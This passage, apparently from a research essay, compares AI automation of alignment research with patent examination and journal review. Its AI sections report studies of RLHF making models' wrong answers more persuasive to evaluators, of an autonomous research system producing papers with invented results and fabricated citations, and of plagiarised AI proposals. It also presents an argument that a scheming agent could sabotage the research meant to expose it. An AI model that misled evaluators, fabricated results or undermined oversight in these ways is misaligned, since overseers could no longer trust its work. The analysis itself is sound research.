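A careful reader could allow for a shared theory that the papers state openly, but it is harder to allow for assumptions that nobody has noticed, including biases that all the human reviewers share. The assessors could keep the task manageable by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent picked the papers, they would have to trust its choice. Agents may eventually also devise the measures researchers use to judge progress, and a flaw in such a measure would affect all the work that uses it.

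Human scientists share assumptions too, such as physicists' past belief in the aether. In physics, later experiments have usually exposed the bad ones. The paper argues that experiments are likely to help less in alignment, because people might discover an error only after deploying a dangerous system.

### Training on people's approval

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's outputs, and the developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first model to score well with the second. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) describes a simple case of optimisation pressure on a proxy, in which the predicted ratings rose strongly with answer length and training on them consistently made the answers longer.

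Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can make a language model's wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a small model read a passage of several thousand words, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, who could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each one, which they could run on tests of their own.

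The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once to score well with a judge model built from people's ratings of similar arguments and once with a judge model built from general preferences between chatbot replies. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely changed.

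| Training signal | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds, up from 540 before training, so they had not become lazier. But those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

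In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later identified serious faults in the set-up. The original code cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question, and the judge that scored the answers was not given the passage. Because the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the judge couldn't reward answers for being correct, training could improve little except how convincing the arguments were.

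Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on general preferences. They gave the full passage to both the model and the judge, switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. It did not fall as the judge's scores rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming task, though they found that the original experiment's code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on human feedback can in principle give models an incentive to mislead.

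*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes the original authors' reply. They say they withheld the passage from the judge on purpose, to imitate people with no time to check a long source, and that many developers shorten inputs. The critics have the better argument about normal practice, since the original paper presented its set-up as standard and didn't mention the cuts.

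Together, the two results still suggest that optimisation pressure is dangerous when neither the model nor the judge has the means to establish the right answer. Training made wrong answers more persuasive in that case, but made the model more accurate when both had the means. This is roughly what Christiano expected of longer, better-informed evaluations, but it offers little reassurance about fuzzy tasks where nobody can yet establish the right answer.

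### What reviewers miss in a proposal

Research proposals are a natural test of the second view because reviewers judge them before anyone has done the work. In an earlier Stanford University study, experts rated ideas for research on language models, some from human researchers and some from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They rated the AI ideas as more novel. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 19 human and 24 AI ideas, without revealing which were which. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers on the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers. They could see the code but were not told where the ideas came from.

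| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with slightly lower scores, but with so few projects that difference could be due to chance. In most cases an idea's score beforehand was only weakly related to its score afterwards, and for excitement the relation was negative among AI ideas.

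The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work, and one wrote that a proposal would be worth publishing at any conference if the experiments succeeded. Afterwards, they could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative or needed too many resources to run. They also noticed missing comparisons that they could have asked about at the start. Six AI proposals had also included expensive studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, but the result held when Si and colleagues left out those proposals.

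This is good evidence that reviewers overrated one kind of proposal, though the later scores are still reviewers' opinions. Reviewers spent less than an hour on each paper on average. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. The people who carried out AI ideas also spent fewer hours on them, an average of 94 compared with 113 for the other ideas.

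Reviewers had trouble with novelty as well. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that AI-written research was copied and to look for the sources. The experts examined 50 documents, made up of 36 new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with the Stanford group's software, four example proposals that the Stanford group had published, and ten papers by another system, The AI Scientist. They judged that 18 documents, or 36%, matched earlier work step by step or took a large part of their method from it without credit. The researchers who wrote the earlier work confirmed this for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%.

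One of the Stanford examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", followed the method of a 2023 paper under new names. Its "resonance graph", for example, was the paper's weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly items are connected. The 2023 paper's authors agreed that the two methods matched. The reviewers in the original Stanford study had not noticed, as they were rating novelty and feasibility on the assumption that the proposals were honest. Later experts found the source once they had a reason to look. The reviewers' failure therefore supports the critics who told Christiano that expertise includes knowing what to ask.

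Gupta and Pruthi also produced deliberate copies of 480 papers and tried to detect them automatically. A language model given both a copy and its source recognised the match about 89% of the time. Finding the right document was the hard part, as it is in a patent search. When the model had to search for the source first, it succeeded in 51% or 69% of cases, depending on which model was used.

The study included no human proposals for comparison, so it can't show that AI systems copy more than people do. Experts told to find copying may also have overestimated it. In four cases, researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the similarity score by two or more points on a five-point scale, though the count of 12 confirmed cases already reflects those changes.

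The Stanford software's selection process may have contributed. In the original study, the software generated about 4,000 ideas per topic, discarded near-duplicates to leave about 200, and held a tournament in which a language model picked the stronger of two proposals. The ideas that people saw had therefore already been selected for looking good to a language model. If that model and the human reviewers had similar blind spots, the reviewers were likely to overrate the surviving proposals too. Neither study measured whether their blind spots overlapped.

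### Reviewing with the code and logs

A reviewer who can see how the work was done has more evidence to judge it by. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that chooses research questions about AI, runs the experiments and writes the papers without human help. In one 417-hour run, it produced 166 papers at about $1,120 each. The company behind it, Analemma, kept the failures and released the code, logs and raw results of every project. Volunteer experts wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers, scoring them from 0 to 10, where 6 meant acceptance.

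The average rating was 3.17, and no reviewer gave an 8 or a 10. Fourteen papers with only one review averaged 6, as did two of the 95 papers with at least two reviews. Reviewers scored the papers higher for presentation (2.46 out of 4) than for soundness (2.15) or contribution (2.00).

These reviewers' overall ratings followed their scores for contribution most closely, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation), against 0.65 for soundness and 0.45 for presentation. They criticised the experiments most, in 93% of reviews, often because the system had tested a method on too few datasets. So experts who had time and access could tell that well-presented papers contained modest research, much as one would expect from the first view. An automated reviewer scored the papers higher, at 5.00 on average.

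The reviewers also had to check each paper against its code, logs and results. They formally reported an integrity problem in 16.7% of reviews, affecting 39 of the 140 papers. Tang and colleagues went through the full text of the reviews with the help of a language model and found that 44.0% described at least one type of failure on the checklist. Many of these were weak experimental designs or numbers that differed between the text and a table. The more serious failures included invented results (21 reviews), methods or comparisons that didn't match the code or didn't exist (22 reviews), and made-up citations (16 reviews).

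A referee with only the manuscript could have noticed contradictory numbers, but would have struggled to see that a result in a table had no basis in the logs. Among reviews that gave a paper 0, 43.5% reported an integrity problem, compared with 2.0% of those that gave a 6. Reviewers who found invented data would naturally have lowered their ratings, so these figures don't show whether an ordinary referee would have spotted the worst papers. To find out, the organisers would have needed a second group of reviewers who saw only the papers.

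FARS is also a weak test of the second view, because nobody had trained the system on these reviewers' verdicts. Its automatic checks only filtered the proposals and tidied the manuscripts. Reviewers might find it harder to spot the flaws in papers from a system trained on thousands of such reviews.

### Human authors also write for reviewers

People wrote to please reviewers long before AI systems did. The repeated analyses that Hubinger described select for approval, and so does a patent attorney who redrafts a claim until the examiner accepts it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human alignment research contains undetected errors, and argue only that errors in AI research will be harder to find. The reply that people do this too succeeds if AI systems are under about as much pressure to win approval as human authors, but there are reasons to think they are under more.

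The clearest difference is the number of attempts. A conference paper takes so long that most authors can't write many versions and submit the best, but FARS averaged one paper every two and a half hours. In the earlier illustration, choosing from 1,000 outputs instead of ten raised the error in the winner from 1.1 to 2.3.

AI developers can also use far more feedback than researchers can. A researcher might see a few dozen referee reports in several years and has to guess what would have satisfied the referees. A developer who has trained a model to predict people's ratings can use it to score any number of an AI system's outputs, adjusting the system each time. Human authors also differ in background and method, so a reviewer's blind spot will benefit only some of them, whereas many copies of one model could all learn to exploit it. Most researchers also want to be right as well as published,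 if only because others may later expose their mistakes.

People overseeing AI have some advantages. The FARS reviewers could read the full record of each project, which referees seldom see. A developer can also easily rerun an experiment or change how the system reports its work. But these advantages only help if someone uses them, and with three reviewers per paper, a system that produces 166 papers in under three weeks would already need about 500 reviews.

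In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that poor evaluation would also slow the automation of other sciences and of AI development itself, which gives companies commercial reasons to improve evaluation. But he adds that mistakes in those fields may matter less, and that the improvements may come too late to help with alignment.

If this view is right, patent offices and journals should show the same pattern. Applicants who can make many attempts should get more weak work approved than those who can't, even when the same evaluators judge both. Extra time should still help, as on the first view. It should help most when evaluators can use it to check something the author didn't write, such as the prior art or the raw results, and least when they can only reread the author's account.

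## The view that light screening and later challenge suffice

The first two views disagree about how well people can judge new work. The law professor Mark Lemley, in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), asked instead how much it is worth paying to judge it well. Rational ignorance is economists' term for choosing not to learn something because finding it out would cost more than it is worth. Lemley accepted that examiners miss earlier inventions and grant many patents they should refuse. But most patents never affect anyone except their owners, so he thought the office should screen applications lightly and leave the courts to examine closely the few that turn out to matter.

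### Lemley's arithmetic

About two million US patents were in force when Lemley wrote. Around 2,000 a year were litigated, and about 125 reached trial. He estimated that at most 2% of patents are ever litigated. Nobody knew how many patents earn royalties without a lawsuit, but he guessed that owners litigate or license about 5%. Companies want the rest for other reasons, such as impressing investors or having something to trade if a competitor sues. Owners let nearly two-thirds of patents lapse early by not paying the renewal fees, which then ran from $830 to $2,910.

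Lemley then worked out what would happen if examiners spent 36 hours on each application instead of 18. He assumed applicants' costs would rise by half, because they would pay higher fees to the office and their lawyers. He also assumed 10% fewer applications, patents and disputes.

| Annual figures | 18 hours | 36 hours |
|---|---|---|
| New applications | 196,900 at $20,000 each | 177,200 at $30,000 each |
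| Refiled applications | 78,100 at $5,000 each | 70,300 at $7,500 each |
| Cost of obtaining patents | $4.33 billion | $5.85 billion |
| Cost of lawsuits and licensing | $2.62 billion | $2.36 billion |
| Total | $6.95 billion | $8.21 billion |

The extra scrutiny would cost $1.52 billion a year and save $262 million. Lemley calculated that for about the same net cost, lawyers and courts could spend over 1,000 more hours on every patent in a lawsuit.

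Some of these inputs were guesses, so he varied them. If owners licensed 15% of patents, at a higher cost each, the saving would rise to $476 million. If the extra hours caught every patent that courts would later reject (46% of those that reached a final ruling on validity), the saving would rise to $1.21 billion, still too little to cover the cost of those hours. On his figures, closer examination would pay for itself only if it prevented 58% of all spending on patent lawsuits and licensing.

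Lemley also thought the later check would be better. The most damaging evidence against a patent is often an earlier sale or use that appears in no database. An examiner in a hurry won't find it, but a competitor accused of infringement may already know about it and has a strong incentive to look for it.

Lemley considered several objections. The owner of a bad patent can demand a payment just below the cost of a lawsuit, and a sensible company will pay. He put the avoidable cost of such demands at no more than $443 million a year. Even added to the $262 million, that is less than half the cost of the extra examination. Bad patents may also frighten competitors out of a market, but he thought this rare, because most companies don't read each other's patents. He took delay more seriously, since the final court ruling on a patent's validity came an average of 8.6 years after the grant, and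 in many cases 13 or 14.

Lemley's plan also requires courts to judge validity for themselves. US courts presume that a granted patent is valid and demand clear and convincing evidence against it, as though the examiner had studied it thoroughly. Lemley wanted them to cancel any patent that was more likely than not invalid. Otherwise the examiner's brief review would settle many of the cases he was relying on courts to decide.

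### The reply from Frakes and Wasserman

Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced several of Lemley's guesses with estimates and reached the opposite conclusion. Patent examiners get less time per application when they are promoted. For compound tools, for example, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours at grade 7 to 10.2 hours at grade 14. Using records of 3.9 million applications from 2001 to 2017, Frakes and Wasserman compared the same examiners' decisions at different grades, allowing for experience and technology. The applications an examiner handled at grade 14 led to 78% more appearances in lawsuits than those handled at grade 7.

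From such differences, Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling every examiner's time would cut the number of patents granted by 27%, or about 80,000 a year according to a review on the law site Jotwell. They count lawsuits in pairs of one patent and one case, because a case can involve several patents.

| Effect of doubling examination time | Annual value |
|---|---|
| Extra staff costs at the patent office | $660 million cost |
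| 2,436 fewer patent-lawsuit pairs, out of 5,561 | $491 million saved |
| 272 fewer challenges heard within the office, out of 378 | $112 million saved |
| 0.56 fewer rounds of argument per application | $301 million saved |
| Total savings | $904 million |

They discounted the savings on lawsuits and challenges by 3% a year because those come later.

Lemley assumed that 10% fewer patents would mean 10% fewer disputes. Frakes and Wasserman instead estimated that 27% fewer patents would cut litigation costs by 44%, partly because the remaining patents would be better. If they are right, the patents that hurried examiners let through account for a disproportionate share of litigation costs, and less of the extra scrutiny would go to patents nobody cares about.

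The other difference is lawyers' fees. Eighteen extra hours on each of 275,000 applications would cost about $430 million even at the staff costs Frakes and Wasserman used years later, so most of Lemley's $1.52 billion must be applicants' lawyers' fees. Frakes and Wasserman expected those fees to fall, because examiners with more time wrote better rejections and settled applications in fewer rounds. Their conclusion depends on this $301 million saving, because without it the savings come to $603 million, less than the cost.

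The estimates also left out some benefits, such as lower prices for consumers and freedom for later inventors, which would strengthen the case for more examination time. Jotwell's reviewer called the estimates the best available but doubted some of the assumptions, including that the office could hire enough examiners of the same quality. The reply makes a good case for giving examiners somewhat more time, but it doesn't show that they should examine every application as thoroughly as a court would.

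Lemley answered with a study of drug patents that had been through the courts, *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (Tu and Lemley 2022). It found that examiners who handled several related applications in effect had more time, because they earned credit for each one, but many copied their rejections from one application to the next. Examiners had found only 44 of the 383 earlier documents that courts used to rule drug patents obvious. Tu and Lemley concluded that more hours alone would achieve little. Copying is a natural response to near-identical applications, though, and these examiners still earned credit for finishing cases. The promotion data are better evidence about what extra time does. In a separate paper, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) again found that time limits lead examiners to grant weak patents, in this case on secondary features of drugs.

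The two sides disagree less about what to do. Drug companies usually know in advance which patents will matter, so Tu and Lemley would require them to identify those patents and have a team of three senior examiners review the applications. Their proposal would keep light screening for most inventions but drop it where the stakes are clear from the start.

### When the United States stopped examining patents

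From 1793 to 1836, the United States did not screen inventions before patenting them. Under its first patent law, of 1790, a board of three senior officials could refuse an invention that was not new or not important enough. The *Patent Act of 1793* replaced this with a petition to the Secretary of State, whose department came to grant every application that followed the right form and included the fee. People could then object to a patent only after it was granted. They could challenge it when defending a lawsuit, and in some circumstances rival inventors, competitors and ordinary citizens could also ask for it to be revoked, as Beauchamp describes in *Repealing Patents*.

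A committee under Senator John Ruggles set out the results in April 1836, in the *Senate Report Accompanying Senate Bill No. 239*. The department had granted an average of 26 patents a year in the 1790s and 776 in 1835. The committee believed that a "considerable portion" of all patents were void. Some people copied a machine in the office's model room, altered it slightly and applied for a patent in the next room. They then sold the rights, state by state or county by county, to buyers who could not spot the fraud. Others patented things that had long been in public use and threatened to sue the users.

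The victims had a motive to challenge these patents, but most of them paid. A genuine inventor could sue, but lawsuits were expensive and often heard in distant courts, and the committee thought a wise inventor would usually put up with the injustice. Good patents also lost value because buyers couldn't tell them from bad ones. The committee wanted the office to "arrest injury and injustice at the threshold", and Congress restored examination that July. Two decades later, in a report that Scientific American printed as *Commissioner of Patents*, the head of the patent office was still criticising European countries for leaving patents to "the impoverishing process of protracted litigation".

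The committee was arguing for its own bill, and it didn't count the void patents. It also attributed part of the growth to the rise of American manufacturing after the War of 1812. Still, the episode is evidence against relying on challenge alone, which Lemley did not propose. He thought examination usefully forces applicants to narrow their claims, and that shifting the burden of checking onto competitors is unwise beyond some point. The low fee may also have mattered. The committee's figures imply about $30 per patent, against $585 in England, so fraudulent applications cost little to make compared with the expense of fighting them.

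### Challenging a patent today

In 2011 Congress created inter partes review, a cheaper alternative to the courts. A challenger asks the patent office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board to cancel a patent because of earlier patents or publications. If the office agrees to open a review, a panel of judges normally rules within a year. The challenger has to show only that the patent is more likely than not invalid, the standard that Lemley wanted courts to use.

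Few patents go through this process. Frakes and Wasserman's figures imply that the board hears fewer than one challenge for every 1,000 applications examined. European competitors could object more easily soon after a patent was granted, and Lemley reports that they did so for about 6.5% of patents in the mid-1990s. Frakes and Wasserman put the cost of a US challenge at about $450,000. A court case with $1 million to $10 million at stake costs the two sides about $4 million if it goes to trial, though only about 4% of cases do.

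Challengers concentrate on patents already in dispute, as Lemley would hope. According to patent office figures in C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), over 80% of reviews run alongside a lawsuit in which the same challenger attacks the patent's validity. But 54% of petitions target a patent that other petitions also target. C4IP, an advocacy group, complains that a small company can defeat one challenger and then have to pay to fight the next. Later challenge therefore burdens owners of good patents as well as owners of bad ones.

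Challengers have the opposite complaint, that a company that gets a patent cancelled also frees its competitors, who paid nothing toward the challenge. For drugs, Congress dealt with this by giving the first generic manufacturer to challenge a patent 180 days without competition from other generics. Drug companies can still wear challengers down by holding many patents on one drug. Tu and Lemley mention Vascepa, a heart drug with 61 listed patents, each of which would need its own review.

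The patent office has recently made reviews harder and then somewhat easier to obtain. In March 2025 it began considering first whether to reject a petition for reasons unrelated to the patent's validity, such as a lawsuit already under way. It refused about 60% of petitions on such grounds that June, according to *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* (Squires and Duffy, 2026). In October 2025 the office's director, John Squires, took over all decisions on whether to open a review. Petitions fell sharply at the end of the year, according to Law360's *PTAB Filings Crashed After Squires And Stewart's Shake-Ups*. In June 2026 the office waived the 14-day deadline for asking the director to reconsider a decision to open a review, according to *Squires Waives Deadline for Director Review Requests of Institution Decisions* (McDermott, 2026).

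By September 2026 the share of petitions that Squires refused on discretionary grounds had fallen to 15%. Squires and Duffy say that companies have adapted to the new rules, which probably means that they no longer file the petitions he would refuse. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that reviews have become easy to get. Since 16 November, panels of judges have again decided whether a challenge is strong enough to hear, but Squires can turn it away first.

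These changes affect Lemley's argument because he assumed companies could challenge the patents that matter. If they can't use the board, they must go to court at far greater cost or pay the patent owner. The initial examination may also be getting weaker. At a September hearing, senators asked whether the office had given up quality to clear its backlog, according to Law360's *Squires Confirms PTAB Judges Will Resume Institution Calls*.

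### Correcting the scientific record

Journals also rely on later correction. But a wrong paper rarely costs any particular person money, so few people have a strong reason to challenge it. Researchers have therefore had to organise the checking themselves.

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported its attempt to repeat 100 studies from three leading journals. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did, and their effects were about half as large on average. A similar project in cancer biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. Eight years later, it had completed 50 experiments from 23 of the papers. None of the 53 papers described its experiments fully enough for others to repeat them without asking the authors. So even a well-funded group may be unable to check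 published work.

Formal correction is slow. In 2013 Grant Steen, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang calculated an average of 33 months from publication to retraction for 2,047 biomedical papers. *The Lancet* took 12 years to retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism, and vaccination rates in Britain fell in the meantime. Many readers also miss corrections. A court can cancel a patent for everyone at once, but researchers can go on believing a result after it has been retracted or has failed to replicate. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found in 2021 that only 12% of the papers citing a study after a failed replication mentioned the failure.

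Some journals have moved review to after publication. F1000Research publishes a paper after basic checks, then invites referees and posts their names and reports beside it. A paper that attracts no referees stays online without a verdict. Since 2023 the biology journal eLife has published every paper it sends out for review, along with the reports and a short statement of how important the findings are and how strong the evidence is. Its editors still choose which papers to send out. Both journals give readers more information than acceptance alone would, but neither makes it more likely that someone will repeat the experiment.

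### Which AI errors people can correct later

Patents and papers suggest that we can rely on later correction only if errors become visible, someone has a motive to look for them, and people can undo the harm. Lemley's argument uses all three conditions, though he does not list them. A bad patent becomes visible when its owner threatens someone, that person has a reason to attack it, and most of the harm is financial.

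*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that an AI safety assessment may fail the last condition. Bowkis and colleagues accept that most fields correct their mistakes through trial and error, though less reliably where hypotheses are hard to verify, as in psychology. But if people deploy a dangerous system after wrongly assessing it as safe, it could cause catastrophic damage before anyone corrects the mistake.

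Under this plan, each new agent also joins the workforce that assesses the next one. A scheming agent approved by mistake could therefore weaken later checks by sabotaging the research meant to expose it. Patent examination doesn't carry this risk, because the owner of a bad patent doesn't help judge the next application.

The argument is strongest for systems more capable than today's. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models often reveal their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. Developers can correct a mistaken assessment of such a model after release, as long as the model can't do lasting damage first. A developer who increases capability in small steps might hope to find each mistake while it is still minor. This works only if a small increase in capability never causes a large increase in the harm a system could do, and nobody knows whether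 that is true.

Many other AI outputs are much easier to correct. The table shows how the three conditions apply to a few of them. Neither Lemley nor Bowkis and colleagues make this comparison.

| AI output | Do errors show themselves? | Who has a motive to look? | Can people undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New layout for a shop's website | Yes, customers run into them | The shop, which loses sales | Yes, by restoring the old version |
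| Counterexample to a famous conjecture | Yes, anyone can redo the calculation | Other mathematicians | Yes, by withdrawing it |
| Routine research paper | Only if someone repeats the work | Hardly anyone | Usually, unless people have acted on it |
| Code with a hidden security flaw | Often only after an attack | The owner, but also attackers | Not once private data has leaked |
| Safety assessment of a very capable AI system | Perhaps only after deployment | The developer and the public | Perhaps not |

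Only the first two meet all three conditions. Other examples that meet them include ordinary software that its owner can restore to an earlier version, and engineering designs that someone will test before building. Some alignment research comes close. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known faults in AI models that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, so other researchers can rerun the tests. But the paper warns that these tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in actual use, and that its results may not extend to research that is harder to supervise.

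Even where all three conditions hold, there can be too much bad work for later challenges to correct. When Lemley wrote, taking a new application through the patent office cost about $20,000, which must have discouraged many hopeless ones. In 1836 it cost $30, and there were more bad patents than people could challenge. The FARS system can likewise write a paper for far less than it costs to repeat most experiments.

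Lemley's essay also describes a compromise that AI developers could borrow. Under the Japanese system of the time, an inventor could register an invention without having it examined, but had to request an examination before enforcing the patent. An overseer could likewise let AI agents produce any number of drafts and plans, and look closely only at those that someone is about to act on. This saves nearly as much effort as light screening and doesn't depend on being able to undo harm. The overseer still has to be able to judge the work before anyone acts on it, which for a safety assessment means before anyone deploys the system.

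## How often patent examiners are wrong

Whether light screening is justified depends on how many bad patents examiners approve, which nobody can count directly. Researchers instead compare examiners' decisions with those the same examiners made when they had more time, and with the judgments of colleagues, foreign patent offices, courts and internal reviewers. Estimates of the share of US patents that were wrongly approved range from about 1% to 28%, depending on the method.

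### When examiners get less time

Frakes and Wasserman had already studied whether time pressure leads to more grants when they replied to Lemley. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014), they used the cuts in hours that come with promotion, which roughly halve an examiner's time per application between grades 7 and 14. They collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012. Here too they compared each examiner with their own record at lower grades, since those who reach the top may have been lenient all along. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a small group of examiners, so a promotion shouldn't bring easier cases.

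The grant rate rose with every promotion. It was 19 percentage points higher at grade 14 than at grade 7, compared with an average grant rate of 68%. The difference shrank to 11 points when Frakes and Wasserman controlled separately for years of experience, and to 9 when they looked only at examiners who had been promoted all the way from grade 7 to grade 14. Examiners with less time also found less of the prior art themselves and made fewer rejections for obviousness, the most time-consuming kind. Owners were less likely to renew patents granted at higher grades, and later patents generally cited them less.

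Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours per application as those at grade 7, the grant rate would fall by 14 percentage points and about a fifth of patents would not exist. That fifth is an error rate only if examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, as Frakes and Wasserman assume. But new examiners may reject too readily, in which case some of the later grants are corrections. There is a hint of this in the data, since grant rates rose by nearly 8 percentage points between an examiner's first two years and the next two, apart from the effect of promotions.

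Matcham and Schankerman (2023) object in *Screening Property Rights for Innovation* that promotion may change examiners' rewards and motivation as well as their hours. But the grant rate jumped on promotion to grade 14 and then fell by about 2 points over the next few years, which doesn't look like examiners gradually caring less. The last two promotions also reduce supervision, but the rate had already risen at the earlier ones. Time is therefore a likely cause of the higher grant rate, as we would expect if checking is easier than producing.

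### The luck of the draw

Random assignment provides another way to test examiners' accuracy, because it gives them similar applications. If one examiner grants far more than another, at least one of them must often be wrong. Suppose one grants 80 of 100 applications and a colleague grants 60 of another 100 just like them. Whatever the correct number of grants is, they have made at least 20 mistakes in 200 decisions, or 10%. They may have made many more, because an examiner can grant the right number of applications but choose the wrong ones.

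Real examiners differ a great deal in how often they grant patents. Matcham and Schankerman found that 80% of the variation in grant rates was between examiners of similar seniority in the same technology centre, one of the office's broad divisions. Each centre covers many kinds of invention, so some of that variation is legitimate.

Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat (2012) examined about 10,000 applications filed in January 2001 and found that grant rates rose steadily with an examiner's years of experience. They couldn't tell whether experience made examiners more lenient or whether lenient examiners stayed longer. Frakes and Wasserman found the same steady rise when they compared examiners with one another. When they followed individual examiners over time and allowed for promotions, the grant rate rose early, levelled off and then declined, returning to its starting level after 14 years.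 Much of the apparent effect of experience was therefore due to promotions and to which examiners stayed.

### The same invention at several offices

Companies often apply to patent one invention in several countries, so several examiners judge it as part of their normal work. In *Low-Quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder*, De Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) traced 408,133 inventions filed between 2000 and 2006 at two or more of the five largest patent offices (the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and China). Other offices refused 25% of the inventions for which the US office had granted patents.

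A refusal elsewhere may only mean that the other office is stricter. To separate strictness from mistakes, de Rassenfosse and colleagues assume that an office grants a patent when

merit of the invention ≥ the office's standard + adjustments + random error

The invention has the same merit in every patent office. The adjustments account for influences such as a local applicant or a long list of claims, and the random error covers whatever would change if another examiner in the same office took the case. A grant is mistaken if the invention's merit falls short of the standard plus the adjustments.

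The estimated standards, in standard deviations of the random error, are 0 for China (the baseline), 0.90 for the United States, 1.21 for South Korea, 1.84 for Europe and 2.40 for Japan. With average adjustments, an invention with a 50% chance of getting a patent in the United States would have about a 7% chance in Japan.

In a 2019 text of the study, 19.2% of the US patents had been refused elsewhere because the US standard was lower, 4.8% because another office made a mistake and 1.2% because the US office did. *Patent Quality in the United States* (Harutyunyan, Chervenak and colleagues, 2024) gives a US figure of 4.9%, taken from the published version. Mistaken refusals were more common than mistaken grants, at 5.1% of all US applications against 1.1% in the 2019 text.

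This method can't detect a mistake that every office makes. If examiners in Tokyo, Munich and Virginia all miss the same article, the three grants count as correct. The method also measures each office against its own usual practice, so an office that granted everything would register no mistaken grants. Japan has the highest rate of mistaken grants, 9.5%, largely because it sets the highest standard.

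The raw counts give a less favorable picture of examiners than the model does. For inventions filed at exactly two offices, the offices agreed 72% of the time. If each office had granted applications at random at this group's average rate of 82%, they would have agreed 70% of the time. The comparison is rough because it pools pairs of offices with different standards, but it only weakly supports the prediction that separate evaluators will agree more often than chance.

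### Patents that reach a court

Courts study a patent much more closely than any examiner can, and they often disagree with the patent office. Miller (2013), in *Where's the Innovation*, collected 980 patents on which courts had made a final decision about novelty or obviousness, in lawsuits filed between 2000 and 2010. The courts found 37% of them at least partly invalid.

Such figures are a poor guide to patents in general, because the parties choose which disputes go to trial. Imagine 1,000 disputed patents, of which 100 are clearly invalid, 800 are clearly valid and 100 could go either way. Where the result is obvious, the parties settle to save the cost of a trial. Only the 100 uncertain cases reach judgment, and courts find about half of those patents invalid, although the true rate among all 1,000 is about 15%. If 500 of the patents were clearly invalid and 400 clearly valid, the true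 rate would be about 55%, but the rate in court would still be about 50%.

Harutyunyan and colleagues think this explains why invalidation rates are so often between 40% and 60% in US courts, at the patent office's appeal board and in European opposition proceedings. Challenged patents are also few and unusual. The board received 2,072 challenges to the roughly 765,000 US patents applied for between 2011 and 2013. Small companies, universities and other small applicants had obtained 27% of the challenged patents but only 19% of all patents.

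Miller tried to correct for this. He matched each litigated patent with two others filed on the same day, then estimated together what makes a patent likely to reach a decision and what makes it likely to fail. To separate the two, he used foreign ownership, which affects whether an owner goes to court because US lawsuits are more expensive for foreign owners, but which he assumed doesn't affect whether the patent is valid. He estimated that courts would find 28% of all patents at least partly invalid if someone litigated them.

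De Rassenfosse and colleagues reply that patents are selected twice, first when they are disputed and again when the dispute goes to trial instead of settling, and that Miller's method accounts only for the second step. His 28% estimate could therefore be too high or too low. Miller found no significant sign of selection on traits he hadn't measured, but that test depends on his assumption about foreign ownership.

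Court rulings are also an imperfect measure of whether a patent is valid. In Miller's sample, juries upheld 77% of patents and trial judges 64%, while the specialist appeals court upheld 54% of those it decided. They heard different cases, but differences between the patents seem unlikely to account fully for gaps that wide. Because cancelling a patent requires a high standard of proof, courts probably also uphold some invalid patents.

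### Checking a random sample again

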